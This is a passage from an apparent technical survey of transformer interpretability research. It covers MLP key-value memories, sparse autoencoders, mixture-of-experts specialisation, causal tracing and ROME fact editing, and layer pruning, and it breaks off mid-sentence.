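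Studdiford and Lupyan ablated each kind of head in Gemma 4 12B and measured how well the model's pattern of successes and errors still matched that of human participants. The match got much worse without the content-sensitive heads. Removing the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match less than removing random ones. They conclude that the model resembles people because both match patterns and don't rely mainly on abstract models of the world.

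The ablation supports a more modest claim. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so depth could explain part of the difference. Removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, which suggests broader damage. A head that only passes on which object the problem is about would also count as content-sensitive, even though a model that reasoned abstractly would need that information too.

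## What do MLP layers compute?

The heads that complete names in GPT-2 small can't do so without the MLP layers. MLP layers are harder to describe than heads because a layer can contain thousands of neurons and has no attention pattern. Researchers have instead studied which texts activate a neuron and which tokens its output makes more likely.

### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start by writing the layer as a sum over its neurons. Let $k_i$ be neuron $i$'s row in $W_1$ and $v_i$ its column in $W_2$. Without the bias terms,

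$$\operatorname{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Each neuron compares the stream vector with its key and adds its value in proportion to the match. This is almost the same as an older design called a neural memory, which computes $\sum_i \operatorname{softmax}_i(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$. The softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so increasing one reduces the others, whereas any number of MLP neurons can be active at once. An attention head also looks up values by matching keys, but it computes its keys and values from the text, while those of an MLP layer are fixed weights.

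Suppose a neuron's key matches phrases about a period of time that end in "a", and its value promotes "while". If $k_i \cdot x = 3$, the neuron adds $3v_i$ to the stream. If the dot product of $v_i$ with the unembedding vector of "while" is 0.5, the logit of "while" rises by 1.5, so "while" becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits the neuron doesn't change. If $k_i \cdot x$ is negative, the simplest activation function sets it to zero and the neuron adds nothing.

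The formula doesn't guarantee that real keys match patterns a person would recognise, so Geva and colleagues checked whether they do in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 10 neurons from each layer, 160 in total, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. They then asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's 25 passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted a pattern.

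In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were surface features of the text. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, patterns based on topic were more common, and a neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows that shared no particular word. In a larger sample of 1,600 neurons, deleting a passage's last token changed activations less in upper layers than in lower ones.

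In these results, three similar passages out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern, which is a low bar. Only one person judged each key, and nobody judged passages for random keys as a comparison. The strongest activations may also be unrepresentative of the weaker ones, which are far more common.

The researchers then tested whether a neuron's value predicts what follows its pattern. They used the unembedding matrix to find the token that each value promotes most, and compared it with the token that followed the neuron's top passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. So keys and values are linked, but most neurons failed the test in every layer. The test is strict because it allows only one passage and one token per neuron. It also applies the unembedding matrix to early layers, where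 this method, known as the logit lens, can be unreliable.

A single neuron rarely determines the layer's prediction. A typical passage activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. For example, if one neuron adds 3 to the score for "cat" and 2 to the score for "dog", and another adds 3 to "cow" and 2 to "dog", the layer promotes "dog" most, with a total of 4, although "dog" is neither neuron's top token. When the layer's top token did match that of a neuron, it was often a common word such as "the", or the passage was very short. The model may store very frequent patterns in single neurons and combine many neurons for the rest.

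### Values that promote groups of words

A neuron that promotes words for drinks in general would fail the next-token test. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues therefore looked for groups of related words among the 30 tokens that each value vector promotes most (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, 2022). One value vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom".

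This time they included random vectors for comparison. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a group the annotators could name, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. People can evidently find patterns in random lists of words, but they find more than twice as many in real values. The combined output of a whole layer was less readable than a single value. Only 19.7% of its top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2 belonged to a group, leaving out common words and punctuation.

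Geva and colleagues found that MLP layers choose a token mostly by promoting it, not by suppressing its rivals. Their earlier study had suggested that a layer might veto the current top candidate. They examined the 10 neurons that contributed most to the residual stream in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place, these neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average, and the largest single contribution averaged 8.5. When a layer knocked a token out of first place, the average contribution to that token's logit was only 0.1, so the token usually lost its place because the layer pushed other tokens up.

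In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the top candidate's logit. McGrath and colleagues similarly found that late MLP layers in a Chinchilla model often lowered the answer's logit.

The researchers tested whether the groups of words affect what a model writes. They picked 10 values in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and kept the corresponding neurons strongly active. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model also got somewhat worse at predicting text. When the researchers instead used an automatic toxicity score to choose the 10 values, the share fell only to 52.7%.

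### Why a neuron can have several meanings

A key with 3.6 patterns may respond to several unrelated things, which makes its neuron polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) attributes the difficulty of interpreting MLP layers to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

For example, two neurons can represent three features. Suppose feature A sets their activations to (1, 0), B to (0, 1), and C to (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron responds to two features, but later layers can tell the three apart if only one is present at a time. If A and B were both present at a strength of 0.7, the activations would be the same as for C. Sharing neurons therefore causes little confusion when features rarely occur together, as with most specific topics.

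Sparse autoencoders try to separate such features. For an MLP output $y$, a basic one computes

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ usually has more entries than $y$. Training makes $\hat{y}$ close to $y$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero, and researchers treat each entry as a feature. In the example above, $z$ could have three entries, one each for A, B and C.

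A transcoder has the same form but takes the MLP layer's input and learns to predict its output. It can therefore replace the layer, with units that researchers hope are easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers have not settled on an equivalent for attention layers.

### Are learned features better than neurons?

An MLP layer already writes its output as a weighted sum of vectors, as a sparse autoencoder does. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEBench, a standard set of tests, to measure how much a sparse autoencoder's learned features improve on the MLP layer's own features in several models. The table shows the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, along with those for a layer with random weights.

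| Measure | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that are ever active | 0.999 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Variation in the layer's output reproduced | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |
| Splitting of one simple concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of a probe that uses a few features | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
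| How well a written description predicts activation | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Edits that leave other attributes unchanged | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.940 | – |
| Edits that change the intended attribute | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 | – |
| Separating two correlated properties | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |

Most of the scores for neurons and learned features are close, but random weights also do well on some measures. On written descriptions, neurons score only 0.03 above random weights, and the sparse autoencoder scores 0.10 above them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the margins are 0.10 and 0.16. Judging by the raw scores, it is fair to call neurons "nearly as interpretable" as learned features, but learned features beat random weights by more than neurons do. The scores also varied so much between runs and settings that small differences mean little.

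Keeping only the 10 most active neurons raised their description score to 0.772, but those neurons reproduced just 16% of the variation in the layer's output. The sparse autoencoder reproduced about 70%, so neither set of descriptions covers everything the layer does.

One of the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the sparse autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. Much of the transcoder's advantage came from features that respond to surface patterns such as a particular word. These results are much less encouraging than those from 2020, when every key had a pattern, but Ye and colleagues studied a different model and counted a feature only if its top texts had a clear pattern overall.

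About 66% of the transcoder's features pointed in a direction unlike that of any neuron's value vector (a cosine similarity below 0.3), and only 3% closely matched one. The experiment can't show whether the transcoder split the neurons' mixed signals into simpler parts or learned features that the layer doesn't use.

Tests of circuits give stronger support for neurons as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". Keeping about 200 neuron activations and replacing all the others with their averages preserved the choice almost perfectly. Ablating those 200 removed nearly all of the model's preference for one verb over the other. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

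Some earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the MLP layer's output vector instead of the activations inside the layer. Circuits built from the entries of the output vector were about 100 times larger than those built from the activations. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons, but nothing comparable encourages them to align with the entries of the output vector.

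Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name another state's capital. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. However, the 23 neurons were hand-picked from the 257, and a neuron with a clear role in these questions may have other roles elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't establish where the model stores the fact itself.

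### Neurons with a gate

The key-value account needs changing for gated MLPs. A gated neuron has two vectors that read from the stream, and adds

$$\operatorname{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \operatorname{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is 3 and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is 2, the neuron adds about $5.7\,w_{\text{out}}$. If $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is −2 instead, it subtracts the same amount. One neuron can therefore promote a group of words in some texts and suppress it in others. A slightly negative gate value also has an effect, because Swish(−1) is about −0.27.

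Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 models. An enrichment neuron writes in roughly the direction it detects, which strengthens that signal or adds something related. A depletion neuron writes in roughly the opposite direction, which weakens the signal. In all 12 models, neurons in early and middle layers tended towards enrichment, and those in the last layers tended towards depletion.

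In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons, and up to half of those in layers 7 to 11, wrote in a direction similar or opposite to one they read. Most of these were conditional enrichment neurons, which strengthen what $w_{\text{in}}$ detects only when the gate vector also detects something.

The two reading vectors are usually almost perpendicular, but they can still detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both responds positively to a narrower range of inputs than one that reads the same vector twice. One neuron in OLMo-7B seems to check both vectors in this way before promoting "well" in contexts such as after "Oh,".

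This analysis covers every neuron because it needs only the weights, but it doesn't show what the model would lose without those neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early enrichment neurons add related information to a concept and that late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed for the prediction. They hadn't yet tested this with ablation. They also note that in GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates, depletion neurons are mostly in earlier layers, so findings from older models may not carry over to newer ones.

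### What do experts specialise in?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends each token to a few small MLPs, called experts. The evidence suggests that experts don't divide neatly by subject, with one handling medicine and another handling law.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, first compared the neurons inside experts with those in ordinary MLPs. They tested how well a probe could detect each of 58 properties, such as a part of speech or a type of code, from only a few neurons. A single neuron in the best expert often did nearly as well as many, while ordinary models needed more neurons. The difference was largest in models that use a small share of their experts for each token. Total size can't easily explain the difference, because OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses 1 billion per token, did better than an ordinary OLMo model that uses 7 billion.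 But the probes for each expert used only the tokens that the router had sent to it, which may have made the task easier.

Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe whole experts, based on the passages where each expert wrote most strongly to the stream. It described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing the names of chemicals. For most experts, a second model could use the description to tell active from inactive examples with an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.

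In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) described experts the same way and got average scores of only 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. In the *RouterInterp* test, only 15% of examples were positive, so that strategy would score 0.26. The *RouterInterp* test also drew on more than the strongest activations and applied a stricter standard for a match.

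Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert handles many unrelated narrow topics. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one speciality should have all 20 features in one group. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features. One expert responded to both C++ preprocessor commands and herbs and spices.

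Descriptions that covered many of these topics predicted routing better but still far from perfectly, scoring 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 in OLMoE. The strongest passages probably show only one of an expert's functions, which would explain why descriptions based on them look so neat.

Such mixtures have two plausible explanations. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as features can share neurons. Training also usually rewards the router for using all experts about equally, which spreads a topic's tokens across many experts when a batch of training text covers few topics.

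This is compatible with finding clearer neurons inside experts. An expert could have one neuron for C++ commands and another for spices, so each neuron would have a single meaning even though the expert has several. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found a related pattern in small artificial models. Experts that represented more features separately were used less often overall, but usually much more often when those features were present.

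The router itself is simple. It multiplies the stream vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ to score the experts, so for two tokens $i$ and $j$

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert.$$

So tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, derived a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in five models. But quite different vectors can also lead to the same experts. Explaining why a token goes to an expert therefore requires explaining the stream vector, which already contains the effects of all earlier layers.

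The choice of experts also depends on more than the subject of a text. Wang and colleagues ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, the same overlap as solutions to different problems by the same language model.

In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts, but the active experts changed once the model began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers barely affected how well the model predicted the text of prompts, but it made predictions of the answers much worse. An expert that seems unnecessary when the model processes a prompt may therefore be needed when it generates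 an answer.

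## Which components recall a fact?

A common summary of transformers is that MLP layers store knowledge and attention heads move it. A 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes them in roughly these terms, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the evidence that MLPs store facts as strong. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which MLP layers at the position of "Jordan" combine the first name and surname of Michael Jordan and add facts such as "plays basketball". A later attention head then carries the relevant fact to the prompt's last position.

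The experiments behind this summary support much of it, but some attention heads also seem to store facts in their own weights. Determining where a model stores a fact is also harder than it looks.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise:

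1. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored the model's internal vectors.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer, "Seattle".
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one stored vector, at one position and layer, and let the model continue from there.

The effect of restoring a vector is the probability it recovers,

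$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o),$$

where $o$ is the right answer. If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05 and one restored vector brings it back to 0.40, the effect is 0.35.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring attention outputs had a larger effect at the last token of the prompt, in late layers.

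Meng and colleagues then restored a clean vector while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not have this effect. A clean vector in an early layer therefore restores the answer mainly through the middle MLP layers that process it.

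They proposed that each middle MLP layer adds remembered properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the combined information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

### Editing one fact

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights to change the facts it recalls. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP layer's second matrix, $W_2$, as a memory that maps keys to values. In ROME, the key $k_*$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several texts, whereas in the key-value reading of MLP layers each neuron has its own key.

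The value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The researchers find it by optimisation, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W_2 + \frac{(v_* - W_2 k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key perpendicular to $k_*$ keeps its old value, while a key with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $k_*$ receives 60% of the change. Edits are therefore most likely to spill over to subjects with similar keys.

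The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled. The first two columns give the percentage of cases where the model preferred the new, false answer, and the last column gives the percentage where it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

| | Original wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
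| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Edits work in only one direction, so editing the Space Needle's location in the model doesn't change which landmark it gives for Seattle.

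Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18 of 48, which roughly matches the average tracing results. But each edit is optimised only to produce the new answer, so its success shows that a layer can control the answer, not that the layer stored the old one.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact instead of on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many outside the layers that editing methods usually change, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME at different layers and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

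At most layers, a stronger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit, although it should if editing works best where a fact is stored. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. That can't be the whole reason, because they found no useful relationship between tracing and editing success with other editing methods either, or when they measured success on reworded prompts and similar subjects. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing explained only about 3% more of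 the variation even in the last of these tasks, which closely resembles tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. Suppose the middle layers add 6 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit in another layer that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer and leaves the old fact in place. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, mention a related criticism, that ROME may simply insert a "loud" fact. But Hase and colleagues note a difficulty with their explanation. Swapping layers usually damages a transformer badly, so where information enters the residual stream should matter.

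*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the value of localisation depends on the method used to find the components. Some methods select components with a large direct effect on the logits. These mostly convert knowledge into the form the prompt requires, so changing them leaves the knowledge available in other forms. Training only the components that look up the fact made edits and deletions more robust. This answers part of the objection, because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new answer appeared, and focused less on whether the old fact could still be recovered.

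Tracing can still show which vectors carry information about the subject that the model uses on a given prompt. It correctly pointed to the subject's last token, which is also the best token to edit on average. It doesn't show that the weights at the traced layer are the only place the model stores the fact or the best place to change it. A successful edit at that layer is also weak evidence for the tracing result, because editing elsewhere might have worked just as well.

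### Three steps from subject to answer

To recall a stored fact, the model has to pick the right fact about the subject and bring it to the position where it predicts the next word. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) traces this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

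The first experiment prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over several adjacent layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

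The subject's position accumulates information related to the subject. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the stream there and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing ten early MLP layers at this position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. These results are good support for the MLP half of the common summary, although the logit lens is only approximate in middle layers.

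Heads then extract the answer. The model's final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's output at the last position for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When the answer was extracted, it ranked first in the attention layer's output but only about 1,000th on average among the tokens at the subject's position, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent fact about the subject.

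To see whether heads hold facts themselves, Geva and colleagues passed the embeddings of the subject's tokens directly through each head's OV circuit:

$$G = E^{\top} W_{VO}\, E.$$

Here $E$ contains the token embeddings and $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output weights. Each row of $G$ shows which tokens the head promotes when it reads a given token. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten tokens for part of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL these cases involved 150 heads, and the most frequent ones encoded hundreds of subject-answer pairs.

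This calculation uses no MLP layer, so the association must come from the head's weights and the embeddings. The embeddings already contain some facts about a name, so the head may not hold the whole association. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that MLPs store facts and heads only move them.

### Several weak signals that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that extraction itself has several parts. They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's direct contribution to the answer's logit by the tokens it came from, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. This gave three kinds of head:

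- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They promote things associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads do the reverse and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads draw on both.

MLP layers add facts at the subject's position, but at the last position they also promote many countries without favouring the right one. "The MLPs store the fact" therefore describes only part of what they do in recall.

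Together, these signals can produce an answer that none of them gives alone. For example, if subject heads add 3 each to "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 3 each to "Italy" and "Spain", then "Italy" has the highest total, 6. Some subject heads also promote irrelevant facts, such as "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered the logit. Because later layers can compensate for an ablation, Chughtai and colleagues removed only each group's direct path to the logits. The table shows how much this raised the model's loss.

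| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

All the groups helped, but some hardly mattered for certain relations. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the kinds of head is partly arbitrary. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one relation head did favour the right sport for each athlete. It no longer did so when the researchers stopped the relation words from attending to the athlete's name, so the head was using information about the subject that had already moved to the relation's position.

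The account may also help explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Training strengthens a path that looks up B from A's position, but that path does not look up A from B.

### Do newer models recall facts the same way?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as in earlier work. In Qwen2.5 models, early attention layers at the same position also had a large effect, sometimes larger than that of the MLP layers. DeepSeek models built on Qwen showed this pattern too, but one built on Llama didn't.

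Their other tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding the most influential attention layer at its corrupted value reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most influential MLP layer. But zeroing five adjacent early attention layers sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top predictions. Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing test more and conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. However, Llama-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in this test, so model family doesn't fully explain the difference.

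Early heads could be essential without storing any facts. A name usually has several tokens, and heads have to bring them together before an MLP layer can recognise the subject. If zeroing attention leaves the MLP layers with only the end of a name, they can't retrieve the right facts.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation, in a model that writes by filling in masked text. Restoring the first attention layer alone gave an effect of 0.238, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single MLP layer had an effect much above 0.03, which shows that the lookup is spread over layers. The results don't prove that the MLP layers depend on the attention layer, because the MLP outputs stored from the clean run already include whatever the attention layer contributed.

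### When the text contradicts a stored fact

If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is, the model can answer from the prompt or from the fact it has stored. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work that found "memory heads", which favour the stored fact, and "context heads", which favour the text. Context heads sound much like retrieval heads, which copy from a long input, but the two definitions may not identify the same heads.

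Whether a model answers from the text or from memory depends partly on how well known the fact is. In the same paper's tests of five models, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the text by 31% to 40%. If the odds were 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, a 35% fall would bring them to 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. This applies when the prompt makes both answers candidates, for instance because the model has already given its own. The tests measured only the models' answers, so they don't show that well-known facts activate memory heads more strongly.

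Stored facts can also contradict each other. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found that the heads that matter most in such conflicts are mainly in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B, some were in the first layer, but the study relied on the logit lens, which is least reliable there.

Heads selected as memory heads or context heads on one kind of prompt may be reacting to the prompt's wording. Kadir and colleagues encountered this problem with network records, where probes meant to detect retrieval reacted to the wording of the question. Before calling a head a memory head, researchers would need to test it on the same facts with differently worded conflicts.

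## What does each layer contribute?

In many models, factual recall depends first on MLP layers and then on attention in later layers. If other tasks follow a similar order, researchers should be able to assign functions to whole layers. The first and last layers seem to have distinct roles. The layers in between are harder to tell apart, and some models answer exam questions almost as well with a quarter of them removed.

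### From grammar to meaning

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, measured how deep in BERT different kinds of linguistic information appear. They trained probes on eight labelling tasks while keeping BERT's own weights fixed. For each layer $\ell$, one probe could use the outputs of that layer and all earlier ones. If adding layer $\ell$ improves the probe's score by $\Delta^{(\ell)}$, the average depth at which BERT resolves the task is

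$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

For example, if layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 2 adds 3 and layer 5 adds 1, the average layer, weighted by points added, is (1×6 + 2×3 + 5×1)/10 = 1.7.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The 12-layer version had the same general order. This order fits the finding by Geva and colleagues that MLP keys respond to surface features in lower layers and more often to topics in upper layers.

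Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, but information about meaning was spread over most of the network, so the layers don't divide neatly into lower ones for grammar and upper ones for meaning. Individual sentences also departed from the usual order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes labelled "toronto" as a place in the lower layers, and switched to "organisation" (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Probes also don't show which layers use the information.

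### Measuring how much a layer changes

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed a simple score for a layer's importance. If $X_{i,t}$ is the stream vector that enters layer $i$ at position $t$, the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output:

$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\left[\frac{X_{i,t} \cdot X_{i+1,t}}{\lVert X_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert X_{i+1,t}\rVert}\right].$$

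Block influence (BI) is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving a layer. If the vector (3, 4) enters a layer that adds (4, −3), the result is (7, 1), the cosine similarity is 25/(5 × 7.07) = 0.71, and the score is 0.29. If the layer adds the same (4, −3) to (30, 40), the similarity is 0.995 and the score is only 0.005. The score therefore depends on the length of the input vector as well as on what the layer adds.

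A layer with a low score can still determine the model's answer. Suppose the unembedding vectors of two candidate tokens differ by (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this difference with the layer's input, (30, 40), is 0, so the two tokens are equally likely. After the layer adds (4, −3), the dot product is 5, and one token is clearly more likely. Although the score doesn't measure what a layer does, it is a useful guide in practice. Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher scores tended to raise perplexity more.

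### Removing layers

Men and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring layers from several models without retraining them. The table shows benchmark scores before and after removal. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible ending to a short passage, and in XSum it summarizes a news article.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, 9 of 32 layers removed | Llama 2 13B, 10 of 40 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 → 44.0 | 55.0 → 54.7 |
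| HellaSwag | 71.3 → 53.0 | 74.8 → 66.6 |
| XSum | 19.4 → 0.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for the larger model on MMLU.) Over 13 tests, the two models kept 86% and 92% of their average score. These percentages overstate how much ability the pruned models kept, because the scores include points that guessing would earn, such as 25% on a four-choice test like MMLU. In a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, removing nine layers left the MMLU score at about 43% but made the model much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

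Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a block of adjacent layers and then trained the model briefly to repair the join. They chose the block whose input and output had the smallest angle between them, which was usually deep in the model but did not include the last layer. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at very different points:

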